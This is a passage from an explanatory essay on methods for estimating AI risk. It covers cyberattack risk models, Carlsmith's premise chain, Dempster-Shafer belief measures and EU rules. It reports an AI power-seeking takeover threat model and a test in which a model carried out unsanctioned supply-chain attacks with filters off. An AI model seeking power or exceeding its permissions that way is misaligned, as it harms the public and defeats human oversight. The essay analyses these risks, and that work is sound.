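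The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, so that the analysts can later work out the marginal risk. Public data are scarce, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often stay silent. To count gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies, the analysts assumed that each of the three largest ransomware suppliers had 150 client groups and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They narrowed this down to a most likely number of 10 gangs, with a 5% chance of fewer than 1 and a 5% chance of more than 40. Anyone with better data on the suppliers can replace the assumed 150.

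An expert reviewed each set of figures. To test these reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose measurements of what AI can do. The cyber models use two benchmarks (standard tests) of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real security flaws.

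The fifth step connects the scores to the factors. Experts estimate each factor for an attacker who has an AI system that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the ransomware scenario and recruited nine. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates per round. This was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

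Finally, a computer simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of expected annual losses.

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks increased it further. But the October 2025 systems reduced the expected loss from espionage by the most capable states and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the reduction also arose because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did.

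The number of gangs shows how this can lower a result. The method calculates the mean of such a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If we treat 1 and 40 as the limits and 10 as the most likely number, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5 gangs. If an estimator kept 10 as the most likely number but gave limits of 5 and 15, the mean would fall to 10. The expected loss would fall by about a quarter, even though the estimator had no reason to think there were fewer gangs.

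The estimates also depended on who made them. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also made mistakes, and one estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The first results support that argument, since a rating of "moderate" alone would have hidden the problem with the ranges.

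The methodology paper gives the example of a claim that, if a model passes a certain score, we can be 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Expected damage is an average over possible outcomes, so the claim is easy to misread as a 90% chance of $1 billion of damage next year. The expected damage would be $1.5 billion a year if one year in a hundred brought $150 billion of damage and the other 99 brought none. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, very large losses account for much of it, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

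They also don't model how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes attacks easy, in which case 40 gangs each have a 20% chance of success. Otherwise, 10 gangs each have a 2% chance. If each gang makes one attempt, the average number of successful attacks is (8 + 0.2) / 2 = 4.1. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average chance of success gives 25 × 11%, or 2.75, which is a third too low.

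### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Models of this type often include a "leak" term, a small probability that harm occurs by a route the model doesn't contain. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model would also want the total risk from AI cyberattacks, but the nine scenarios don't add up to that total because each had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate.

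Probabilistic risk assessment is the method nuclear engineers use to trace how failures of parts could combine into an accident. It works well for a power grid, whose parts have known failure rates. But a neural network doesn't divide neatly into such parts, and an AI system may fail in ways no designer anticipated. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover more of the possibilities by having assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and ask what harm each could lead to. The assessors then trace the possible routes from the system to society, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

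Instead of precise probabilities, the assessors choose bands that each cover about a factor of ten. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Stating each factor as a band avoids the false precision of invented decimals, but multiplying bands quickly produces a wide range. If three factors lie between 10% and 100%, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 1%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A range that wide may still be enough to rank risks, but it often can't show that a risk is below a threshold.

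A systematic search can still miss possible events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from AI. When a company tests a new drug, doctors don't know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how serious it can be. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, analysts can't even list the events that need probabilities.

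The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that teams of writers keep producing detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each scenario.

The US government already has insurers do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers must estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium-137 in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The probability of that exact attack is practically zero, but it serves as an example of a category, which is also how Kaplan and Garrick understand scenarios. An underwriter who wanted the risk of radioactive attacks on cities would have to price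 the whole category, because pricing only the attack described would give far too low a figure.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that writing scenarios should stay independent of estimating their probabilities. This also seems right for practical reasons. Writers have to make a disaster vivid and coherent, which may raise people's estimates of its probability. Naming a specific route to disaster seems to have had this effect in the survey of AI researchers. If the writers also had to defend a probability, they might leave out scenarios that sounded too strange. Estimating probabilities can also calm people, because a vague fear may look less likely once someone has to spell out each step. However, the proposal can't show how many catastrophes remain unimagined, so a long list of scenarios with estimated probabilities doesn't guarantee that the total is nearly complete.

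### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Unlike cyberattacks, an AI takeover has no history from which to estimate a baseline. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith therefore divided one route to takeover into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on all the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
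| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

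Carlsmith's result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The chain makes it easy to see where people disagree and how much each disagreement matters. Someone who gives the third premise 80% and accepts the other probabilities gets about 10%. Changing the last probability from 95% to 100% adds less than a third of a percentage point.

But 5.1% is the probability of only one route to AI catastrophe. If terrorists used AI to cause a pandemic, none of the last four premises would have to be true. Even a takeover could happen with the third premise false, if a careless company deployed a dangerous system when a safe one would have been almost as easy to build. If all other routes together had a 5% chance and were independent of Carlsmith's, the total would be 9.8%. A purely conjunctive model, in which every step must occur, is biased downwards as an estimate of the total because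 it assigns the other routes a probability of zero.

The number of steps can also affect the estimate. Someone who gives 80% to each of six premises gets a product of 26%. If an analyst splits each premise into two, consistent answers would average about 89%, and the product would still be 26%. But people who use 80% to mean "probably" may give it to all twelve premises, for a product of only 7%.

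Listing what survival requires, instead of what disaster requires, biases the estimate of risk upward. Nate Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas a single failure could be enough for disaster. If survival required six things, and each had a 65% chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster would be 92%. This calculation leaves out ways of surviving that don't need all six, just as Carlsmith's leaves out other ways of failing. An estimator could calculate the risk both ways and look for the missing routes that explain the difference.

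Finer steps have a drawback in the cyber models too. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert estimating whether a state will break into a network can draw on experience of how such attempts turn out, whatever method the attackers use. Splitting the question by method will inevitably leave some methods out. They therefore stop splitting when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than having the expert consider all the methods together.

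### One set of inputs, several headlines

Carlsmith gave one probability for each premise, but people disagree widely about all of them. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates replaced the single probabilities with the range of answers people gave, and simulated many combinations. Most produced a low risk, and a few a very high one. His headline figure, a geometric mean, was about 1.6%.

A smaller example shows how much the choice of summary matters. Suppose a disaster requires three premises to be true, and we think each premise is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the three uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations.

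| Premises at 90% | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

A newspaper could accurately report the same estimate as an average risk of 12.5%, a geometric mean of 2.7%, an even chance that the risk is below 1%, or a one-in-eight chance that it is above 70%. Readers would probably think these were the views of four different people.

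The average, 12.5%, is again the right summary for calculating expected deaths. Using 2.7% instead would make the estimate almost five times too low. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' opinions, but that is a different task from averaging over one's own uncertainty. The full table is more useful than any single summary because it shows that most of the 12.5% comes from one combination. Research that could rule out this combination would therefore be very valuable.

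The average risk depends on how the uncertainties are linked. If one unknown fact made all three premises either 10% or 90%, the average risk would be 36.5%, nearly three times as high. Murray and colleagues therefore take the estimates for all the factors in a simulated case from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing different experts' answers would hide that link.

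### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Even a well-stated estimate can show that a system is safe enough only if somebody has said how much risk is acceptable. AI developers commit to precautions in documents called safety frameworks, but these mostly set limits on capabilities rather than on risk. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer applies specified safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk in this process, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

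*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and found that they generally failed to define quantitative risk tolerances. By contrast, the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit specifies both the event and the unit of exposure. An AI developer that adopted a similar limit would have to define both before it could test whether it met the limit.

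A numerical limit would make developers' claims easier to check, but one limit might not suit every system. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. They add that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefits are available more safely. On that view, the 0.2% in the invented example might be acceptable for an agent that finds and repairs dangerous security flaws, and unacceptable for one that does nothing an older, safer version can't do.

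## How to report ignorance separately from probability

In the template for the coding agent, the developer gave a best estimate of 0.2% and a range from 0.02% to 2%. A reader still can't tell how much evidence supports those numbers. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance as a separate number.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn takes two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

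Plausibility(X) = 1 − Belief(not X).

The die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Belief in not rolling one is 2/6, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Lohn's probability estimate is 1/3, the share of stars among the three visible sides.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1999), in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, interprets Belief as the probability that a claim is provable. For the die, Belief is the ordinary probability of rolling a side that we know has a star, and Plausibility is the probability of rolling a side that might have one.

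The estimate of 1/3 is less secure, because it assumes that the unseen sides resemble the visible ones. If each unseen side had an even chance of a star, the probability would be 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't require such an assumption. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an engineering example in which an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that component A caused a failure, and knows nothing about the other possible causes, B and C. Splitting the remaining 70% equally would give B and C 35% each, but the expert has no evidence for those figures. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst assign the 70% to a group of components without dividing it. B then has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 70%.

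### Confidence triplets

For catastrophes, Lohn writes an expert's judgement as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn drops the ignorance and rescales the rest:

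p = C / (C + N).

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims that the only remaining uncertainty is chance. A policymaker who trusts that expert can act on the 25% and has little reason to pay for more research. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so the policymaker has good reason to fund research before doing anything irreversible, and shouldn't be surprised if next year's estimate is 3% or 80%.

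Lohn applies the idea to FRI's worried and sceptical groups, whose estimates of 25% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 250. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. But Lohn infers from the groups' stated reasons that the worried group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N. The worried group cited the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out others, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

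The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal. An expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about everything else has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], which the formula converts to 100%. When ignorance is large, the result depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. Raising N from 0.003 to 0.009 in the second triplet of the table, and lowering I to match, reduces the probability from 25% to 10%. Lohn compares ignorance to a prior of 50%, but giving even odds to everything unknown would convert the original triplet to 49.9%, not 25%.

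### Combining two experts

Lohn's main example has two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose each is certain that there will be no catastrophe to the extent of the remainder, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
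- one for and one against: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

The 0.29 is the conflict (K). Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − K, or 0.71, so that they add up to 1 again. The combined triplet is [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the experts admit some ignorance, there are more products, because one expert's ignorance doesn't contradict the other's certainty. In general,

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K), where K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂.

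An analyst who considers both experts only 30% reliable can multiply their certainties by 0.3 and assign the other 0.7 to ignorance. The triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], and

C = (0.0027 + 0.0315 + 0.042) / (1 − 0.0261) ≈ 0.078.

Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, is meant for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

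| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

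The experts' answers are the same in every row, but Belief in catastrophe ranges from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming. This variety also creates many opportunities for risk hacking.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because, when neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule reduces to Thorn's formula for overlapping reference classes, which treats 50% as neutral. This matters more as risks get smaller. Two estimates of 1%, for example, combine to about 1 in 9,800. If the analyst instead assigned each expert's remaining 99% to ignorance, the combined Belief would be about 2%, some 200 times higher.

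The rule also assumes that the experts have independent evidence. Combining the first expert with an exact copy lowers the 15% to 3%, although the copy adds no evidence. People who study AI risk read many of the same papers, so an analyst who applied Dempster's rule to a large panel would count the same arguments many times.

### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give bad results when experts strongly disagree. In his example, as Sentz and Ferson retell it, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other combinations conflict, so K, the total conflict, is 0.9999. The rule divides by 1 − K, so the combined Belief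 in a tumour is 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 100%, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. Yager's rule would give it a Belief of 0.01% and assign the other 99.99% to ignorance.

According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for evidence theory, R. Haenni showed in 2005 that the surprising result comes more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from Dempster's rule. There is a good case for this, because the first doctor gives concussion a probability of exactly zero and the second does the same for meningitis. If neither doctor can be wrong, a tumour is the only possibility left. If the analyst treats each doctor as 99% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a tumour a probability of about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion 49% each.

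The rule can handle strong disagreement only if the analyst allows for fallible experts. Otherwise, a single expert on AI who gave the triplet [0, 1, 0] would reduce the combined Belief in catastrophe to zero, even if a hundred others each gave it 90%.

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl found that common ways of encoding if-then statements in belief-function theory lead to counterintuitive conclusions when an analyst chains the statements together. That is a drawback for arguments like Carlsmith's, which consist of conditional steps. But Pearl also conceded, in a passage Lohn quotes, that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

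### Asking experts for a triplet

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to add but may be hard to answer. We can tell that half of the die is hidden because we know it has six sides. An expert on AI can't count the relevant facts that nobody has discovered, so they have no comparable basis for reporting an ignorance of 0.7 or 0.996. The public's estimates of extinction risk shifted enormously when FRI changed the format and examples, and we have no evidence yet that triplets would be more stable.

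Lohn's main aim is to describe and communicate risk better. The two questions could help with that even if nobody turned the answers into numbers, because an expert who has to state the case against catastrophe separately gives others something to check. Lohn doesn't claim that the answers would be more accurate than probabilities. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities, although judging an expert's reliability may be easier than judging whether the expert's claim is true.

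If a regulator set a limit on Belief in harm, companies would have an incentive to test less, as they do under a limit on observed frequency. A limit on Plausibility would give them an incentive to test more. But the Plausibility of almost any unstudied disaster is close to 100%, including disasters that might follow from *not* building a system. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. Such numbers would be a reason to investigate, but they would not show that a disaster is likely.

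### Intervals, sets and distributions

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give an interval, like the pollster's range of 40–60% for the share of people who have stolen from a shop. If an engineer knows that a valve and its backup each fail once in a hundred uses, but not how the failures are related, the chance that both fail is anywhere from zero to one in a hundred.

An interval doesn't show which values are more likely, or how the probabilities of different events are related. If the probability that a model has a hidden flaw is between 10% and 90%, the probability that it has none is also between 10% and 90%. Someone who sees only the two intervals could mistakenly use 90% for both.

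Imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. If a coin is known to be fair, every member gives heads 50%. If nothing is known about the coin's bias, the members' probabilities for heads can range from 0 to 100%. Reporting a single probability of 50% in both cases would hide this difference in knowledge.

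However, a committee whose members hold every possible opinion can't learn. Ten pieces of evidence brought the pessimist and the optimist about AI almost into agreement. But if a committee had members at every value from 0 to 100%, those at 0% and 100% would never move, and the rest would still fill the range between them. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that it isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Leaving out the extreme members avoids it, but then the estimator has to choose the cutoff.

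Evidence can even widen a committee's range of probabilities. Suppose someone writes the true answer to an obscure yes-or-no question on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. Before the toss, every member gives heads 50%. If the coin lands with "yes" showing, it has landed heads if and only if the true answer is "yes". The members' probabilities for that answer range from 0 to 100%, so their probabilities for heads now do too. The same would happen if "no" came up. Each member has reasoned correctly, but it is odd that they could all predict before the toss that they would stop agreeing.

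Bayesians can instead keep a single distribution over an unknown frequency. Suppose two estimators both expect 25% of a developer's models to fail a safety test, one from a record of 100 models and the other from a record of four. If the next four models pass, the estimator with the long record lowers the expected failure rate to 25/104, or 24%, and the one with the short record lowers it to 1/8, or 12.5%. Their estimates move by different amounts because their original distributions differed, even though both averaged 25%. But a decision about the next model alone depends only on the average, so both estimators would have made the same decision before those four passes.

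An estimator who reports a distribution must also choose its shape, often without evidence for one shape over another. Suppose an estimator knows only that the annual risk of some disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If every probability in that range is equally likely, the average risk is about 5%. If instead every X in "1 in X" from 10 to 1,000 is equally likely, the average is about 0.47%, less than a tenth as much. Lohn objects that such assumptions about shape are rarely justified.

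### A decision with a wide interval

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an AI model to be released. The release would save 2,000 lives through better medicine, but it might cause a disaster that kills a million people. If only the expected number of deaths matters, the government should allow the release when the probability of disaster is below 0.2% (2,000 / 1,000,000). Experts agree only that the probability is between 0.001% and 1%, so the expected deaths from a disaster are between 10 and 10,000.

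| Rule | Expected deaths from disaster | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest probability | 10 | Release |
| Use the highest probability | 10,000 | Don't release |
| Treat every probability in the range as equally likely | about 5,000 | Don't release |
| Treat every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely | about 1,450 | Release |
| Reject an option only if it is worse at every probability in the range | 10 to 10,000 | Either |

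The government should be given the interval, because officials who received only the average of 0.5% would not learn that the evidence also permits a release. A Bayesian can rightly point out that the interval only postpones the judgement, since the government has to do something, and whatever it does will make sense only if the probability is on one side of 0.2%.

Rules for acting without a precise probability can lead someone to miss a guaranteed gain over a series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100% may refuse each bet when it is offered, but accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could require accepting at least one of the bets. According to the Stanford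 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged it, but critics point out that this rule has counterintuitive results in other cases. A regulator could make a similar mistake by separately rejecting two safety measures that were certain to help if adopted together.

The width of an interval matters only if the interval includes the probability at which the decision changes. If the release would save 20,000 lives, the government should allow it at any probability from 0.001% to 1%. If it would save only five, the government should refuse it throughout that range. If it would save 2,000, researchers need to find out only whether the risk is above or below 0.2%.

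## Whether policy should rest on these estimates

A government can compare a risk with a legal limit only if both refer to the same event, unit and conditions. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how a mismatch can mislead officials in either direction. Suppose a law bans any AI model with more than a 1% chance per year of completing an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A minister who hears that Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs, and assumes it behaves the same way in ordinary use, will think the model is far over the limit. But AISI measured that rate in security exercises with the filters off. With the invented figures used earlier, about 3 in 100 million ordinary sessions would end in an attack. If customers start only 10,000 sessions a year, the yearly risk is about 0.03%, so the minister would be wrong to ban the model under this law.

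The developer could mislead officials the other way by quoting the per-session risk of 3 in 100 million, which looks more than 300,000 times lower than the yearly limit. At a billion sessions a year, that risk means about 29 attacks, so an official who compared the two figures would probably approve a model that was far over the limit.

### How officials use the numbers

In policy debates, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, these estimates mostly signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant. Such a number may mean little even when it is first given. The US regulator Lina Khan, speaking as an optimist, put the chance of extinction at 15%, but this was her own degree of belief, and the figure as quoted has no date, conditions or method attached. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only at a probability about a thousand times lower (0.015%). A legislator who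 heard that Khan was optimistic could draw the opposite conclusion from one who heard that she saw a 15% chance of extinction.

### What EU law requires of an estimate

The EU has given risk estimates a more formal role, but *Article 3* of its AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, without a formula, exposure unit or time span. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the article's definition of a safety component but not its definition of risk. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk.

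Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a more detailed code of practice. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would start enforcing the underlying rules.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a developer that signs to estimate the probability and severity of every large-scale ("systemic") risk it identifies, set criteria for acceptable risk, and include a safety margin for flaws in its tests and safeguards. The developer may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would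 no longer hold.

The estimate can still be very vague. A developer may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" would presumably qualify. The tiers that developers normally use to judge whether a risk is acceptable must refer to the model's capabilities but need not include a risk estimate, so a developer could follow the code without comparing a probability with a limit. Developers also write their own criteria, which leaves room for risk hacking. The code requires "state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so developers may disagree about which methods those are.

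The code is more specific about capability forecasts. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may use surveys and forecasts combined from several sources.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can build up a relevant track record on AI milestones, so these forecasts can help policymakers if the milestones matter. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate, but thought this definition of parity was too undemanding for the forecast to mean much for policy.

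### The demand for a public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is to using probabilities of extinction by AI in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify costly policies to the public.
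2. If a policy depends on a probability, the government must be able to justify that probability too.
3. No known method can justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on such probabilities.

Their example is a restriction on open releases of AI models, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from those models. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic research, and they think companies may find the forecasts useful for private decisions.

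Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the third step covers past frequencies, theory and personal judgement. They reject past frequencies because they think no reference class is close enough. A theory can give a precise probability without any past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physics similarly helps people estimate the risk from asteroids. For AI, researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far more tenuous than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the system.

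The remaining basis for these estimates is the forecasters' own judgement. In FRI's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more, even after months of debate. Their written reasons included speculation that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record on other questions is enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of this risk. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same bias.

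Even a large dataset may not be enough for a reliable estimate of extinction risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deaths per attack followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times lower.

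titotal also describes how modesty can inflate an estimate. Someone who knows little about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so answer 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that social factors inflate estimates of AI risk. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can show commitment to the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. titotal mentions biases in both directions. Films about killer AI may raise people's estimates, but people may also avoid frightening information or assume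 that the future will resemble the present. Neither source measures these effects, so a government can't use them to work out how far to adjust an estimate.

These are convincing arguments against presenting the experts' 3% as an established fact, but less convincing ones against using a wide range. A citizen who can reasonably reject 3% may find it much harder to justify being certain that the risk is below one in a million.

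### Replies to the argument

If nobody can justify an estimate of the risk, confidence that it is low is also unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about probabilities, and it needs the kind of support they say is unavailable. Their view of the burden of proof can explain why a government shouldn't restrict AI without good evidence, but it can't show that restrictions would be harmful. The demand for public justification also applies to permitting AI development, because people who might die in an AI disaster could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small enough to impose on them.

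Defenders of forecasting add that officials who avoid numbers still make judgements of probability. An official who calls a risk "not urgent" has made one, but nobody else can tell what it was. Numbers also allow others to find inconsistencies. Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These answers can't all be right, because the chance of such an attack followed by extinction would be 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate for extinction overall. If she had only called each event "unlikely", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, so this is a better argument for asking officials for probabilities than for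 trusting the answers.

A lack of data can also be a reason to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would take an 80% forecast of an alien landing seriously without evidence. But if astronomers had reliably detected aliens due to arrive in twenty years, governments would prepare even though no method could supply a probability of disaster. AI is between these cases. Capable systems exist and are improving quickly, but it is still disputed whether people could lose control of a much more capable one.

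Even an accurate p(doom) is not enough to choose a policy, because a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. A programme that lowers a risk from 10% to 9.99% reduces it by 0.01 percentage points. A programme that lowers a different risk from 0.1% to 0.05% achieves five times the reduction, provided the two disasters are equally bad. The change is especially hard to estimate for AI because there is no clear baseline. Climate scientists can model a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. AI companies, by contrast, work on making their systems controllable partly because customers want controllable products, so it is unclear what "no safety effort" would mean.

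### A low bar for a large harm

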